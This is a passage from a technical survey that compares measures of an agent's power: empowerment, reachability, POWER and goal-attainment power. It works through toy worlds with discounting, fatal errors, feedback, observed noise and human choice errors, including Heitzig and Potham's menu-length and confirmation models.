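As in the four-button room, a goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival has attainable utility equal to discounted reachability. A goal that gives a reward of 1 only if the agent is in the left room after ten steps has attainable utility 0.65, the same number as the ten-step empowerment.

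### Discounting as a risk of being stopped

A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% risk, before every try, that the process ends. Each step then has a 10% chance of ending the process without success, a 9% chance of success and an 81% chance of changing nothing. The agent therefore succeeds before the process ends with probability 9/19, which is again about 0.47.

Ji and colleagues measure empowerment from the outcome at a random stopping time instead of after a fixed number of steps. In the hub, their version equals the discounted reachability of either room, so it is 0.47 bits at γ = 0.9. In one of their grid worlds, where a narrow door joins two areas, empowerment at γ = 0.5 was high at the door and in the middle of each area. At γ = 0.95, the high values were around the door.

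In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) try to avoid choosing a horizon. On their grid, 32-step empowerment was nearly the same everywhere, because the agent could get from almost any cell to almost any other in that time. They instead add up the empowerment at every horizon, multiplying the weight by a factor λ for each further step. For the hub, over a long episode, this sum divided by the total weight is p / (1 − λ(1−p)), which equals the share w in POWER if λ = γ. However, Schneider and colleagues warn that the two factors serve different purposes.

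The choice of time scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent gets only one try. Its chosen door opens with probability 0.6, and otherwise the agent is stuck permanently in a third place with its own random reward. Each room then has a maximum reaching probability of 0.6, empowerment is 0.6 bits at every horizon, and POWER is 0.6 at every discount factor. The agent at the hub scores lower on all three measures over short time scales and higher over long ones. The ranking changes at γ = 0.926 for both discounted reachability and POWER (with a random reward for the hub), and between eight and nine steps for empowerment. Eight-step empowerment therefore ranks the one-try agent higher, while nine-step empowerment and undiscounted reachability rank the hub agent higher.

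Tiomkin and colleagues note that the question of how to choose the horizon comes up regularly, and they suggest that the dynamics alone may determine a characteristic horizon. The hub has a natural time scale, the average wait of ten steps. But the transition probabilities contain no information about how long the agent can wait before it is too late.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Now let each try also carry a probability q of permanent failure, as when the key breaks in the lock and leaves the agent stranded. If x is the probability of eventually getting into the left room, then

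x = p + (1−p−q)x, so x = p / (p+q).

The other formulas change in the same way. Discounted reachability becomes γp / (1 − γ(1−p−q)), and n-step empowerment becomes the eventual success rate times 1 − (1−p−q)ⁿ. In the table, p is still 0.1, and both the hub and the stranded state have random rewards.

| Fatal risk q per try | Rooms possibly reachable | Maximum reaching probability | Discounted reachability, γ = 0.9 | Discounted reachability, γ = 0.99 | Ten-step empowerment (bits) | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
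|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.653 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.640 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.580 |

Possible reachability does not depend on q. The other measures all fall as q rises, but by different amounts. A fatal risk of 1% per try lowers the maximum reaching probability by 9% but lowers discounted reachability at γ = 0.9 by less than 5%, because that discount factor already acts like a 10% risk at every step. POWER falls slowly here because being stranded is worth 0.5 on average. If the hub and the stranded state both give no reward, raising q from 0 to 0.1 cuts POWER from 0.61 to 0.32.

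The undiscounted figure has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the ratio of p to q, so a hub where p is 0.001 and q is 0.0005 has the same maximum reaching probability, 2/3, as one where p is 0.1 and q is 0.05.

Any measure that combines delay and failure into a single number can rate a slow route and a dangerous one equally. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives an example that uses costs instead of rewards. One action costs 3 units and always reaches the goal. Another costs 1 unit but leads half the time to a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal. If the penalty for a dead end is 4 units, both actions have an expected cost of 3. If the penalty is smaller, the dangerous action has the lower expected cost.

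Kolobov and his co-authors think a finite penalty suits some cases, such as a traveller who might miss a concert and lose the price of a ticket. It doesn't suit climbers on Everest, who may place infinite value on their lives. But an infinite penalty makes the expected cost of every route infinite, since no route is completely safe. For cases like the climbers', they rank policies first by the probability of reaching the goal, and use expected cost only to break ties. The first criterion is the maximum reaching probability.

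### Possible, almost certain and most probable

Engineers who check the reliability of networks and software face the same distinctions when they ask, for example, whether a message will always get through and, if not, how often it will. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, separates qualitative questions, which ask whether a probability is exactly 0 or 1, from quantitative ones. This adds a third way to define what an agent can reach, alongside possible reachability and the maximum reaching probability. A state is almost certainly reachable if its maximum reaching probability is 1.

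The word "almost" allows for runs like an endless series of failures at the sticking door, which are possible in principle but have probability zero.

Possible and almost certain reachability depend only on which transitions are possible. To find the states from which a target is possibly reachable, one starts with the target and adds every state with an action that might lead into the set, until no more can be added. The test for almost certain reachability also discards states, keeping only those with an action that never leaves the remaining set and might bring the agent closer to the target. With q = 0, the hub passes, because trying the left door leads only to the left room or back to the hub. With any q above 0, the stranded state is discarded first, and then the hub, because every try might lead to the stranded state. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov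 Decision Processes*, a 2017 paper, notes that the states whose maximum probability of reaching the target is 0, and those for which it is 1, can be found in polynomial time.

Both yes-or-no readings can mislead because they ignore the size of the probabilities. A one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error on each try changes the almost-certain answer from yes to no, though the maximum reaching probability is still 0.99999. Without fatal errors, the answer is yes no matter how rarely the door opens.

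Forejt and colleagues also compute the minimum probability of reaching a state, which is the probability under the policy least likely to reach it. For the stranded state it is q/(p+q), or a third when q is 0.05, because an agent that has to keep trying cannot lower its risk. Maximum probabilities do not show whether an agent can avoid a state. An agent allowed to wait at the hub forever would have the same maximum for each room, but its minimum for the stranded state would be zero.

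### Computing the maximum by repeated updates

The usual method is value iteration, which starts by giving the target state a value of 1 and every other state 0. Each update then replaces the value of every other state with the expected value of the next state under the best action. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the value after i updates is the highest probability of reaching the target within i steps. For the hub without fatal errors, the values are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 after the first three updates, rising to 0.65 after ten. Multiplying the expected value by γ at each update gives discounted reachability instead.

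The best action can depend on the deadline. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, a system can attempt a task by a safe procedure or a risky one. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and otherwise allows another attempt. The risky procedure either succeeds or fails permanently, each with probability 0.5. With time for only one attempt, the risky procedure is better. With time for two, the best plan is to start with the safe procedure and use the risky one if the first attempt allows another, which succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Without a deadline, the best plan is to use the safe procedure every time, which succeeds with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

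Programs often stop when an update changes no value by more than a small amount, such as 0.001. Forejt and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee an answer within 0.001 of the truth, and in the same example the result was off by 0.0015. The error can be far larger. If a try succeeds once in 10,000 times and fails fatally once in 100,000, the true probability is 0.91, but the program stops at an estimate of 0.0001 because the first update changes the value by less than 0.001.

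A safer method also computes an upper bound and stops when the two bounds are close. Starting the same updates from 1 doesn't always work. If the agent can wait at the hub, waiting preserves the hub's current value, so the estimate would stay at 1 however dangerous the doors were. Kueffner and colleagues therefore describe the upper bound as technically more involved. Linear programming avoids the stopping problem and takes only polynomial time, whereas value iteration needs exponentially many updates in the worst case. But *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that value iteration often outperforms general-purpose linear programming on common test problems.

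All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. If they have to be estimated, the undiscounted measure has another problem, which Kueffner and colleagues illustrate with a coin. The probability of eventually tossing heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none, and no one can distinguish the two cases from a finite series of tails. The same is true of a sticking door and a locked one. With a ten-step deadline or a discount factor below 1, the two doors score nearly the same if the sticking one hardly ever opens, so a good estimate needs only a limited number of trials.

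### Disagreements that more time does not remove

At the hub with harmless failures, the values 0.47, 0.65 and 1 all describe the same doors and differ only because the measures treat waiting differently. Empowerment in bits equals discounted reachability when both are evaluated at the same random stopping time, and POWER evaluated at that time increases with both. Possible reachability differs from the other measures for another reason, which is that its yes-or-no answer does not depend on q at any horizon.

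Empowerment and maximum reaching probability can also disagree at every time scale. Suppose each try at one hub opens the chosen door with probability 0.1 and the wrong door with probability 0.025, and is never fatal. At a second hub, each try opens the chosen door with probability 0.1, never opens the wrong one, and is fatal with probability 0.05. An agent eventually gets into its chosen room 80% of the time at the first hub and 67% at the second. At the first hub, it is also more likely to have arrived by any deadline longer than one step, and its discounted reachability is higher at every discount factor. Yet empowerment is higher at the second hub at every horizon, for the same reason that jamming buttons had more empowerment than slipping ones. It is 0.54 bits against 0.20 at ten steps, and 0.67 against 0.28 in the long run.

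Which hub has the higher POWER depends on the reward in the stranded state. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 0.600 for the first hub. For the second, it approaches 0.611 if the stranded state's reward is random and 0.444 if that reward is zero.

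## Fixed scripts, feedback and noise the agent can see

At the hub with the sticking doors, the agent gained nothing by responding to events. In most situations it can learn something useful as it acts, and then it matters that the measures make different assumptions about whether it can respond. The original form of empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the agent follows a script of actions fixed in advance. Reachability and attainable utility are closed-loop, because both take the maximum over policies, and a policy chooses each action based on the current state. Under noise, this difference alone accounts for part of the disagreement between empowerment and the other two measures.

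Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that most empowerment research had used the open-loop version, for which communication theory already had well-developed methods.

### A wind bit

Suppose an agent has two steps. In the first, it waits while a wind bit, which the agent sees, is set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second, it chooses left or right. If the bit is 0, the agent goes the way it chose. If the bit is 1, the wind carries the agent to the opposite side, where it stays.

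Suppose the final state shows only which side the agent is on. The script "wait, then move left" ends on the left half the time, and so does "wait, then move right". Since both scripts give the same distribution of results, two-step empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that looks at the wind can always reach the left by moving left when the bit is 0 and right when it is 1, and it can always reach the right by doing the opposite. The maximum probability of reaching each side is therefore 1. If the two sides have independent uniform rewards, this agent can expect a reward of 0.667, compared with 0.5 for an agent following a script.

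The two kinds of measure agree when both allow policies or both allow only scripts. If the input to the channel is the choice of a policy, the channel's capacity is 1 bit. If reachability allowed only scripts, the agent would reach each side with probability 0.5 whatever it did.

The scripted score can also rise when the agent only waits. It starts at 0 bits over two steps. Once the wind bit is visible, the result of the next move is certain, so one-step empowerment for the remaining step is 1 bit whichever way the bit came up. Optimal value cannot jump like this, because the value of a state already includes the average value of the states that follow it.

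Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove that a closed-loop controller can remove more entropy from the final state than the best open-loop controller, but the extra amount is at most the information it gathers. One of their examples, in which a controller can either leave a bit alone or flip it, has the same structure as the wind example. In the wind example, the agent gathers 1 bit by looking and reduces its uncertainty about the final side from 1 bit to 0, which is exactly the limit. If it misreads the wind 10% of the time, it gathers 1 − h(0.1), or 0.531 bits. It then reaches its chosen side 90% of the time, and its empowerment over policies is also 0.531 bits, the same as for an agent with two buttons that slip 10% of the time.

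### Recording the wind

Now let the final state show the wind bit as well as the side. An observer who sees that the agent ended on the left with a bit of 1 can conclude that the agent moved right. The observer can now work out every script from its result, so the original empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1. The agent is no better off, since a script still gets it to a chosen side only half the time.

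Empowerment can be positive even when an agent cannot reliably reach any single state. With the wind recorded, there are four possible final states, and the agent can reach none of them with a probability above 0.5. Its empowerment is still 1 bit, the same as with two perfectly reliable states, because each script reliably selects a pair of states. Moving left leads to "left, bit 0" or "right, bit 1", and moving right leads to the other two. This qualifies a common description of empowerment as a measure of how many states an agent can reliably reach, which *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) uses for its own objective.

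So, as with the buttons that each had their own jam state, empowerment doesn't discount an outcome merely because the agent can't be sure of getting it. The coin that swapped the lamp's buttons gave the same result, but it landed after the press, when no policy could correct for it. Here the agent can make a correction, but the scripted score would be the same if it couldn't.

### Long paths

Following a script reduces empowerment more when there are more steps. Suppose an agent must cross a ten-step ledge to reach the room with four reliable buttons. At each step, a visible wind bit determines which of two moves is safe, and the other move sends the agent into a pit. An agent following a script survives the crossing with probability 1/1,024. The pit works like a jam state that all the buttons share, so scripted empowerment for the crossing and the final press is 2/1,024 bits, or about 0.002.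 An agent that watches the wind always gets across and has the full 2 bits.

If the agent could instead stay in a room with two reliable buttons, scripted empowerment would be 1 bit in the room and 0.002 bits on the ledge. Empowerment over policies would be higher on the ledge, as would reachability and POWER if neither is discounted.

Gregor and his co-authors built a grid world with the same trap. A narrow corridor runs next to an open square, which has two kinds of cell arranged like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one kind, and only up and down on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes leave the agent where it was, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Gregor's team computed scripted empowerment exactly for scripts of one to six actions. In the square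 it was low and fell as the scripts got longer, so an agent seeking it would stay in the corridor. Agents that chose each action based on their current cell learned to cross the square safely.

They also trained scripted and responsive agents on ordinary grids where a random push followed every step. The table gives the effective number of final states each agent could tell apart, which is 2 raised to its empowerment in bits.

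| Grid | Steps | Scripted | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 cells wide | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 6 cells wide | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open, 10 cells wide | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 cells wide | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 25 cells wide | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

Doubling the number of steps adds almost nothing for the scripted agent, because pushes accumulate as fast as its range grows. These figures are estimates from trained networks, so some of the gap may reflect how well each agent learned. Feedback recovers only part of what is lost to noise. On the four-room grid without pushes, the same algorithm reached about 403 states in 25 steps. A responsive agent can correct for earlier pushes but not the last one.

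### Counting only what actions contribute

Once actions respond to events, ordinary mutual information is no longer a good measure of influence. Suppose the agent in the wind always ends on the right by moving right when the bit is 0 and left when it is 1. Its move then reveals the wind bit completely, so the mutual information between its actions and its observations is 1 bit, even though the agent has no effect on the wind and always ends in the same place.

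James Massey's directed information, introduced in 1990, removes this kind of false credit. For actions A₁, A₂, … and the observations O₁, O₂, … that follow them, it is

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁,…,Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the newest observation, beyond what earlier observations already gave. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) restate a conservation law: the mutual information between actions and observations equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from earlier observations to actions. For the agent that always goes right, the total of 1 bit splits as 0 + 1, because the wind determines its action and the result is always the same, so the action gives no information about it. For an agent that picks a side by tossing a coin and then corrects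 for the wind, the total is also 1 bit, but it splits as 1 + 0.

The agent that always goes right gets what it wants every time but produces no directed information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that, in general, an agent must choose randomly to produce directed information, and an agent pursuing a single goal has no reason to do so. In a related result, Abel's group prove that an agent cannot maximise both its influence on its observations and its responsiveness to them over the same period. Empowerment doesn't penalise a settled goal because it is a maximum over everything the agent might do, regardless of what it actually does.

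Philippe Capdepuy, whose thesis appeared in 2011, defined closed-loop empowerment as the maximum directed information over all policies. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) compares this definition with the original, which requires an agent that can commit to n actions at a time. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) uses directed information from sequences of actions to sequences of states. This quantity is a sum over steps, so it can be computed with a recursion like the one for optimal value. Ruiz-Serra's group explain that this version is never below the original because fixed scripts are among the policies and the final state is part of the state sequence.

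In the wind example, closed-loop empowerment in this sense is 1 bit. But a fixed script also produces 1 bit of directed information, because the sequence of observations always includes the wind. The definition makes two changes, letting the agent respond and recording the whole sequence, and here the second change alone raises the score.

The same point affects a result in Abel and colleagues' paper on plasticity, which states that their definition reduces to the original empowerment when only scripts are allowed. This holds only if both definitions use the whole sequence. The original counts only the final observation, so when that observation shows only the side, it gives 0 bits where directed information gives 1. The mismatch also occurs in the deterministic hub with three side rooms, where the two-step figure for the final state differs from the figure for the sequence.

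### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, wanted a closed-loop measure that still concerns the final state, with an exact value instead of an estimate. Starting from a known state s₀, the agent takes actions A₀ to A_T, observes states S₁ to S_T along the way and ends in S_{T+1}. Then

Process empowerment = max over policies of I(S_{T+1} ; S₁,…,S_T, A₀,…,A_T),

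where each action may depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far.

Process empowerment differs from the feedback capacity of communication theory. Feedback capacity is the largest directed information from a sender's signals to the whole sequence received, when the sender can see what has arrived and adapt later signals. Process empowerment counts only the final state as output and treats the intermediate observations as inputs, together with the actions.

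In a deterministic world, the actions determine the intermediate states, so including those states adds no information and responding to them brings no advantage. Process empowerment then equals the original measure.

To compute it, Tiomkin and colleagues extend the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with random action probabilities for every possible history and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each history given each final state. It then resets the probability of every action in proportion to e raised to the sum of two terms. One term rises with how well the remaining steps can determine the final state, and the other with how well the final state will identify what has already happened. The algorithm repeats these two updates until the probabilities converge. The maximum is a single number, but different action probabilities can reach it, because two actions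 with identical effects can share their probability in any proportion.

The algorithm needs action probabilities for every history, so it takes more computation than using fixed scripts, whose number already grows exponentially with the horizon. It can update the steps in parallel, but so far it handles only discrete worlds.

### A bridge, a hallway and a racetrack

The experiments compare agents that move towards higher scores. At each step, the agent observes where it is, takes the action that leads to the highest score, and then calculates again. It never carries out the action sequences or policies used in the calculation. So even an agent guided by scripted empowerment observes its state before each action. Only its estimate of what it could do later assumes that it can't.

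In the Windy Bridge, a narrow column of cells on the left leads to a three-step bridge over water, and a wide open area lies on the right. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability α the wind instead moves it to one of the four neighbouring cells at random. The agent cannot leave the water once it falls in, so its empowerment there is zero.

Scripted empowerment falls as the agent steps onto the bridge and rises only past the middle, so an agent that follows it stays on the left. Process empowerment rises all the way across. Averaged over the grid, the two are equal at α = 0, as the theory requires. As the wind gets stronger, both fall and the gap between them widens. At α = 0.3, average process empowerment is 2.49 nats (3.59 bits), equivalent to being able to choose reliably among about 12 cells.

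The Hallway adds momentum, since the agent controls only its acceleration. A preset controller pushes the agent to the right, which would work without the horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. With no noise, the controller alone gets stuck from a third of the starting positions. Tiomkin's team let an empowerment-seeking action replace the controller's in a set share of steps. With a horizon of three and no noise, both scripted and process empowerment steered the agent around the obstacle. When a fifth of all steps were random, only process empowerment still worked.

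The Race uses the same mechanics on a square circuit. The controller normally drives the agent around the track, but in a few cells it pushes the agent off, which is fatal. Without noise, either process empowerment or scripted empowerment could compensate for the faulty controller. At a noise level of 0.25, process empowerment kept the agent on the track, but scripted empowerment almost completely failed.

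These worlds are small and hand-built to expose the weakness of fixed scripts. The evidence from the Hallway and the Race consists of sample routes and average scores, without success rates. Still, the results show that ignoring feedback can change what an agent does as well as its score.

### Observed noise counted as influence

The widening gap on the bridge has a second possible cause besides better steering. If the agent observes the complete state, each state depends only on the previous state and action, so the formula for process empowerment simplifies to

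max over policies of [H(S_{T+1}) − H(S_{T+1} | S_T, A_T)].

Only the randomness of the last step counts against the agent. Any earlier randomness that shows in the final state counts in its favour.

In the lottery with 100 equally likely results, an agent with a horizon of two steps sees the result and then stays where it is. Process empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, even though every button does the same thing and directed information is 0. Four buttons that slip 75% of the time give the agent no influence either, but their process empowerment over two steps is 2 bits. Attainable utility averaged over random goals stays at its no-choice value in both rooms, so in these cases process empowerment disagrees with it more than the original measure did.

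On open ground in the Windy Bridge at α = 0.3, a move goes the intended way 77.5% of the time, and the last step subtracts about 1.13 bits from the score. Gusts in earlier steps affect the score only by changing where the agent ends up, for example by pushing it into the water. The average scores therefore can't show how much of the advantage over scripts comes from correcting for the wind and how much from counting the wind as the agent's own influence.

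Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure includes the effect of observed noise. They describe a version that would let the agent respond to intermediate observations but count only its actions as input, and they leave it for future work because their algorithm does not carry over. The wind example suggests that this version has a deeper problem. An agent that picks a side at random and corrects for the wind moves left and right equally often whichever side it picked, so its move alone gives no information about where it ended up. The best any policy can achieve under this version is about 0.12 bits, even though the agent can reach either side with certainty.

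| Measure in the wind example | Final state shows the side | Final state shows side and wind |
|---|---|---|
| Original empowerment (scripts) | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum directed information | 1 | 1 |
| Process empowerment | 1 | 2 |
| Capacity from choice of policy to final state | 1 | 1 |
| Best chance of reaching a chosen side, script | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best chance of reaching a chosen side, policy | 1 | 1 |

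The first four rows are in bits. Treating the choice of policy as the input avoids both problems, because it represents what the agent set out to do. A policy fixes the correction for each kind of wind before the wind comes up, so the wind is never part of the input.

### Skills as inputs

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, apply this last approach to much larger worlds. Like Bastankhah and colleagues, they take a skill as the input and the state at a random later time as the output. They chose closed-loop skills because an ordinary learning agent responds to what it observes, so a score based on scripts would not describe what it can do. Closed-loop skills also let them adapt existing methods for teaching an agent many distinguishable skills. A network identifies the skill from its result, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on empowerment. A second policy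 learns to seek out states where this bound is high.

In this method, the skills always receive the full observation, but the network that identifies them can be restricted to a few variables, which then define what counts as a result. In the wind example, if the network receives both the wind and the side, the skills "always move left" and "always move right" yield 1 bit, the same as the two skills that correct for the wind, so maximising information gives the agent no reason to learn the correction. If the network receives only the side, the first two skills yield no information, and the agent has to learn to use the wind.

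In Craftax-Classic, a survival game with crafting and enemies, the researchers counted only changes to the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because an agent could gain empowerment over these by learning to harm itself. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no outside reward. In a simulation with a four-legged robot and a ball, the agent walked to the middle of the arena when all its variables counted, and walked to the ball when only the ball's position counted.

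Two older script-based methods did worse in the robot tasks. They also estimate empowerment differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much feedback helps. But the tests show that researchers can estimate closed-loop empowerment at this scale.

### Where feedback removes the disagreement

Feedback removes a reversal in the four-button room when the agent is allowed a second press. Each button still slips 30% of the time, but the agent now sees the first result and can either keep it or press again. If it stops when it reaches its target state and otherwise tries once more, it succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. A fixed script gains nothing from the second press, because it can't make that press depend on the first result.

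| | Four buttons, script | Four buttons, responsive policy | Two reliable buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over final states (bits) | 0.64 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Sum of best chances of reaching each state | 2.8 | 3.64 | 2 |
| Average reward in final state, random goal | 0.68 | 0.764 | 0.667 |

Scripted empowerment and the usual, responsive form of attainable utility rank the rooms in opposite orders. When both measures allow feedback, both rank the four buttons higher.

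With only one press, the agent has nothing to respond to, so the original reversal remains. Even with more attempts, the hub with wrong doors and the hub with fatal errors keep their opposite rankings under responsive policies, because by the time the agent sees that it is in the wrong room, it can no longer leave.

Feedback also can't correct for noise that arrives after the last action, as with the scrambling coin. It doesn't help either when the controls work perfectly but affect the wrong things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their example with seven useless switches has a gap between empowerment and goals whether or not empowerment is defined as closed-loop, because the example is deterministic, so scripts and responsive policies give the same score.

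## When the person choosing makes mistakes

In every room so far, the agent knew the transition probabilities and pressed the button it meant to press, but people often don't know the probabilities and often press the wrong button. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a buyer has the power to win. Suppose there are a million tickets and the organisers have already picked the winning number. One ticket is certain to win, so the maximum probability of winning is 1, and the choice of ticket can carry up to 1 bit of information about whether the buyer wins. POWER has the same problem, because it is also calculated using the best policy, whether or not the buyer could find it.

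One fix is to fill the table with the probabilities the buyer believes instead of the true ones. Every ticket then has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so empowerment over winning and losing is 0. But this doesn't help when people know what the buttons do and still press the wrong one.

Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy instead. Let pol be a function that takes a goal and returns the policy the agent would actually follow, which is informally the best one it knows about. Then

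POWER_pol(s) = (1−γ) · E[V^pol(s′)],

where the average covers the reward functions, the action that pol picks in state s, and the next state s′. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

The example is a fork with an astronomically large number of actions, half leading left and half leading right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error soon finds three of the final states but almost certainly never finds the two that each depend on a single action. The figures below assume uniform rewards and γ close to 1.

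| What the agent knows | POWER_pol at the fork | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.75 |

The partly informed agent has more power on the left than on the right, while the fully informed agent has more on the right. Empowerment is 1 bit on the left and 1.58 bits on the right in every row because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows.

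### Mistakes by the machine and mistakes by the person

The same distinction matters in the four-button room. In one version, the person always presses the right button, but the buttons slip 30% of the time. In the other, the buttons never slip, but 30% of the time the person presses one of the three wrong buttons at random.

| | Buttons slip | Person errs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the intended state | 0.7 | 0.7 |
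| POWER_pol | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 (bits) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary POWER | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.64 | 2 |

The person gets the same results in both versions, and the two measures that include a model of behaviour give both versions the same score. Ordinary POWER and empowerment are higher in the second version because they assume the person could stop making mistakes.

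The inequality that Heitzig and Potham proved for ζ = 1 also fails with the person's errors, because goal-attainment power is then 1.49 bits, half a bit below empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the information that actions produce into a part that reflects the person's goal and a remainder they call goal-blind influence. If all four goals are equally likely, the person's presses produce 2 bits, of which 0.64 concern the goal. The other 1.36 bits come from mistakes, which count as influence because a mistaken press still determines the final state.

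### How long a menu should be

A person who errs may do better with fewer options. Heitzig and Potham study a machine that offers someone a menu of k options, each of which leads for certain to a different final state. The person makes Boltzmann errors, which means that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to β times its value. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The option that meets the person's goal has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, so the chance of choosing correctly is

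C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

The same chance applies to each of the k goals, so goal-attainment power is

log₂(k · C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

Adding options raises the first term, because more goals are on offer, and lowers the score through the last term, because there are more ways to go wrong. The two effects balance where 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which gives

k* = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

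For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of choosing correctly | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | −1.36 | 9.97 |

A machine that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's machine would probably offer a number near 19. ("Probably" because they have it choose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, as a safeguard against errors in the measure.)

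They present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but the preferred menu is still long enough that the person chooses wrongly 47% of the time. When β is large, the chance of success at k* is close to (ζ−1)/ζ, which is one half at ζ = 2. Being more careful doesn't raise this limit, because the preferred menu gets longer as β increases, reaching 147 options at β = 5.

Mistakes alone don't limit the menu either. At ζ = 1 the score depends on k · C, which keeps rising towards e^β as the menu grows, so the machine would always add options. The limit comes from combining mistakes with the preference for reliability. Suppose the person's goal is equally likely to be any of 100 outcomes. The person succeeds 17% of the time with the full menu but 10% with a menu of 19, which usually leaves out what they want. The short menu does better only if the person must succeed in two independent attempts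 at the same goal, which happens 5.3% of the time with the short menu and 2.8% with the full one.

POWER_pol sets no limit on the number of options either. If rewards are uniform and the same kind of chooser has β = 3, it rises towards about 0.72 with every added option, because someone who misses the best option still tends to choose a good one. In the menu model, every option but one is worthless.

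The result also assumes a single choice from an unstructured list, with a β that doesn't depend on how the machine arranges the options. Arrangement affects the score even within the model. With 16 options in one list and β = 3, the person finds the right one 57% of the time, for a score of 2.39 bits at ζ = 2. If the machine sorts them into four groups of four and the person chooses a group and then an option, the success rate rises to 71% and the score to 3.02 bits, ignoring the small delay. The formula is therefore closer to a limit on how many options to show at once than on how many to offer in total.

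### Asking before acting

A machine can also reduce mistakes by asking the person to confirm commands. In Heitzig and Potham's second model, a person wants the machine to do either task A or task B. The machine first commits to a number k, and it acts once the person has given a command and confirmed it k − 1 times. Each input takes one time step and is wrong with probability ε. If the inputs disagree, the process starts again.

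A round produces the right task with probability p = (1−ε)^k and the wrong one with probability ε^k. Otherwise, with probability q = 1 − p − ε^k, there is another round. With a discount factor of γ per step, the discounted chance of attaining the goal is

C = γ^k p · (1 + γ^k q + (γ^k q)² + …) = γ^k p / (1 − γ^k q).

The table uses an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99.

| k | Chance of ending with the wrong task | Average number of steps | C |
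|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The best choice is k* = 2, so the machine asks for one confirmation. This removes most of the risk, and the delay from further checks would outweigh the reduction in errors.

A machine that maximises empowerment has no reason to ask. Someone who never errs can get either task for any k, so empowerment is 1 bit in every row if the horizon is long enough. A version of empowerment that discounts delay would be highest if the machine obeyed at once.

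The exact number of confirmations is sensitive to small changes in the formula. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), has the machine ask twice at the same error rate and discount factor. Its formula differs only in not discounting the first round, which changes C to 0.984 for k = 2 and 0.988 for k = 3. In both versions, the two leading choices are less than 0.01 apart. The discount factor matters more, since the later formula favours obeying immediately if that factor is below about 0.936.

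More mistakes don't always call for more checking. With γ = 0.99, the best k is 1 at an error rate of 0.1%, 2 at 10% and 3 at 30%, but 2 again at 48%. A person who errs that often will often fail to confirm a correct command, so long sequences rarely succeed.

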